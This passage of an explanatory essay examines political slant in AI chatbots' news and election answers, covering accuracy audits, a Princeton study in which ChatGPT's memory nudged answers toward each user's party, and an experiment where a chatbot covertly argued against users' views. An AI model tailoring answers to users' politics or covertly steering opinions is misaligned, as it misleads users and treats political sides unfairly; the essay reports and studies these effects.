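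The assistants in the study are also well over a year old. In the BBC's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent. But newer systems did badly on elections in a different test. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in the May audit by Forum AI, 90 percent of four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. If those were the only accuracy failures, at least 54 percent of the answers were factually correct and failed only on bias or sources.

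### Adapting the answer to the user

Two users can also get different summaries of the same events. When a Canadian broadcaster asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answer gave Canada and Mexico as his main targets. Perplexity's answer to a Belgian broadcaster gave the European Union instead. The EBU and BBC call this different "facts" for different users, but the broadcasters used different assistants and asked for different sources, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference.

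Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a much better controlled test, which a Princeton University team ran just before the November 2026 elections. The team warns that the results are preliminary and the numbers may change. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

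Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. The researchers needed two answers in each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If two answers without memory differed by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.6, the effect of memory would be only the extra 0.1.

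That is roughly what they found. Turning memory on added about 0.1 points to the difference, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Sources and tone hardly changed, so the slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised.

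Single answers can change by more than this small average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it, which recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and one rated 0 with it. Memory moved this answer toward the user's party and also made it more neutral. A company that only minimised the difference between answers with and without memory could leave both users with an answer that favours the Democrats.

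The study depends on the judgement of two language models, and 160 people in five states can't represent all users. Its main advantage is realism. Testers usually send questions to a model through a programming interface, with no history attached, so paired requests sent this way can't detect the effects of memory. The Princeton result is much weaker than full mirroring, in which a system adopts each user's politics, but ChatGPT's answers did move in that direction without anyone asking for it.

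### How much hidden slant changes opinions

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a much more deliberate slant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

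One likely reason is that an open conversation stays on the policy, while in ordinary use the subject may come up only occasionally. Conversation also lets a model answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, still far more than the covert slant achieved. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizeable effects on political behaviour as well.

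The covert result is reassuring for anyone who fears that a chatbot could convert its users without their noticing. But the experiment pushed people away from their own views, whereas ChatGPT's memory moved answers toward users' views. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether years of slightly agreeable answers would make partisans more certain or less curious about the other side. A 1-point shift could also matter in a close referendum if millions of people used the same system. And a company that slanted its answers would be treating one side unfairly even if no one changed their mind.

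### One answer, one user or the whole service

Sanger calls neutrality in science news a "service-level concept", meaning that a publisher can achieve it over many reports. The same idea could apply to chatbots, because an answer to "What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally?" doesn't need a matching paragraph about a Democratic rally.

The comparison with newspapers has a serious flaw, because a newspaper's readers can all see the same pages, and a critic can go through a year of them, while a chatbot user sees only their own answers. Suppose a chatbot's memory of its users moves the answers Democrats get 0.1 standard deviations to the left and the answers Republicans get the same distance to the right. If the two groups are equally large, the average across the service doesn't change, so an audit of that average would not detect the slant both groups received.

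Sanger expects an article that introduces a policy debate to be even-handed on its own, and a chatbot's answer to "Should Congress pass the $17 minimum wage bill?" should be too. The user may never ask again, so a later answer can't be relied on to balance a one-sided one.

For narrower news questions, it makes more sense to judge balance across everything one user receives on a subject over several weeks. Someone who asks for five headlines every morning can't expect each set to be balanced. But if the headlines over those weeks report every study that finds job losses and none that finds higher pay, their news is slanted, even if another user's headlines lean the other way.

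The whole service is still worth auditing, because some patterns don't show up in one person's answers. A single citation of a left-leaning site proves very little, but 36.3 percent against 11.9 percent across 168 answers gives a company reason to examine how it finds sources. Checking individual users' answers is harder for outsiders because they need access to private accounts. The Princeton team let participants read every answer and hide personal details before sharing anything. A company already has that access. With users' permission, it could run the same comparison for each new model and publish how far memory shifts the answers.
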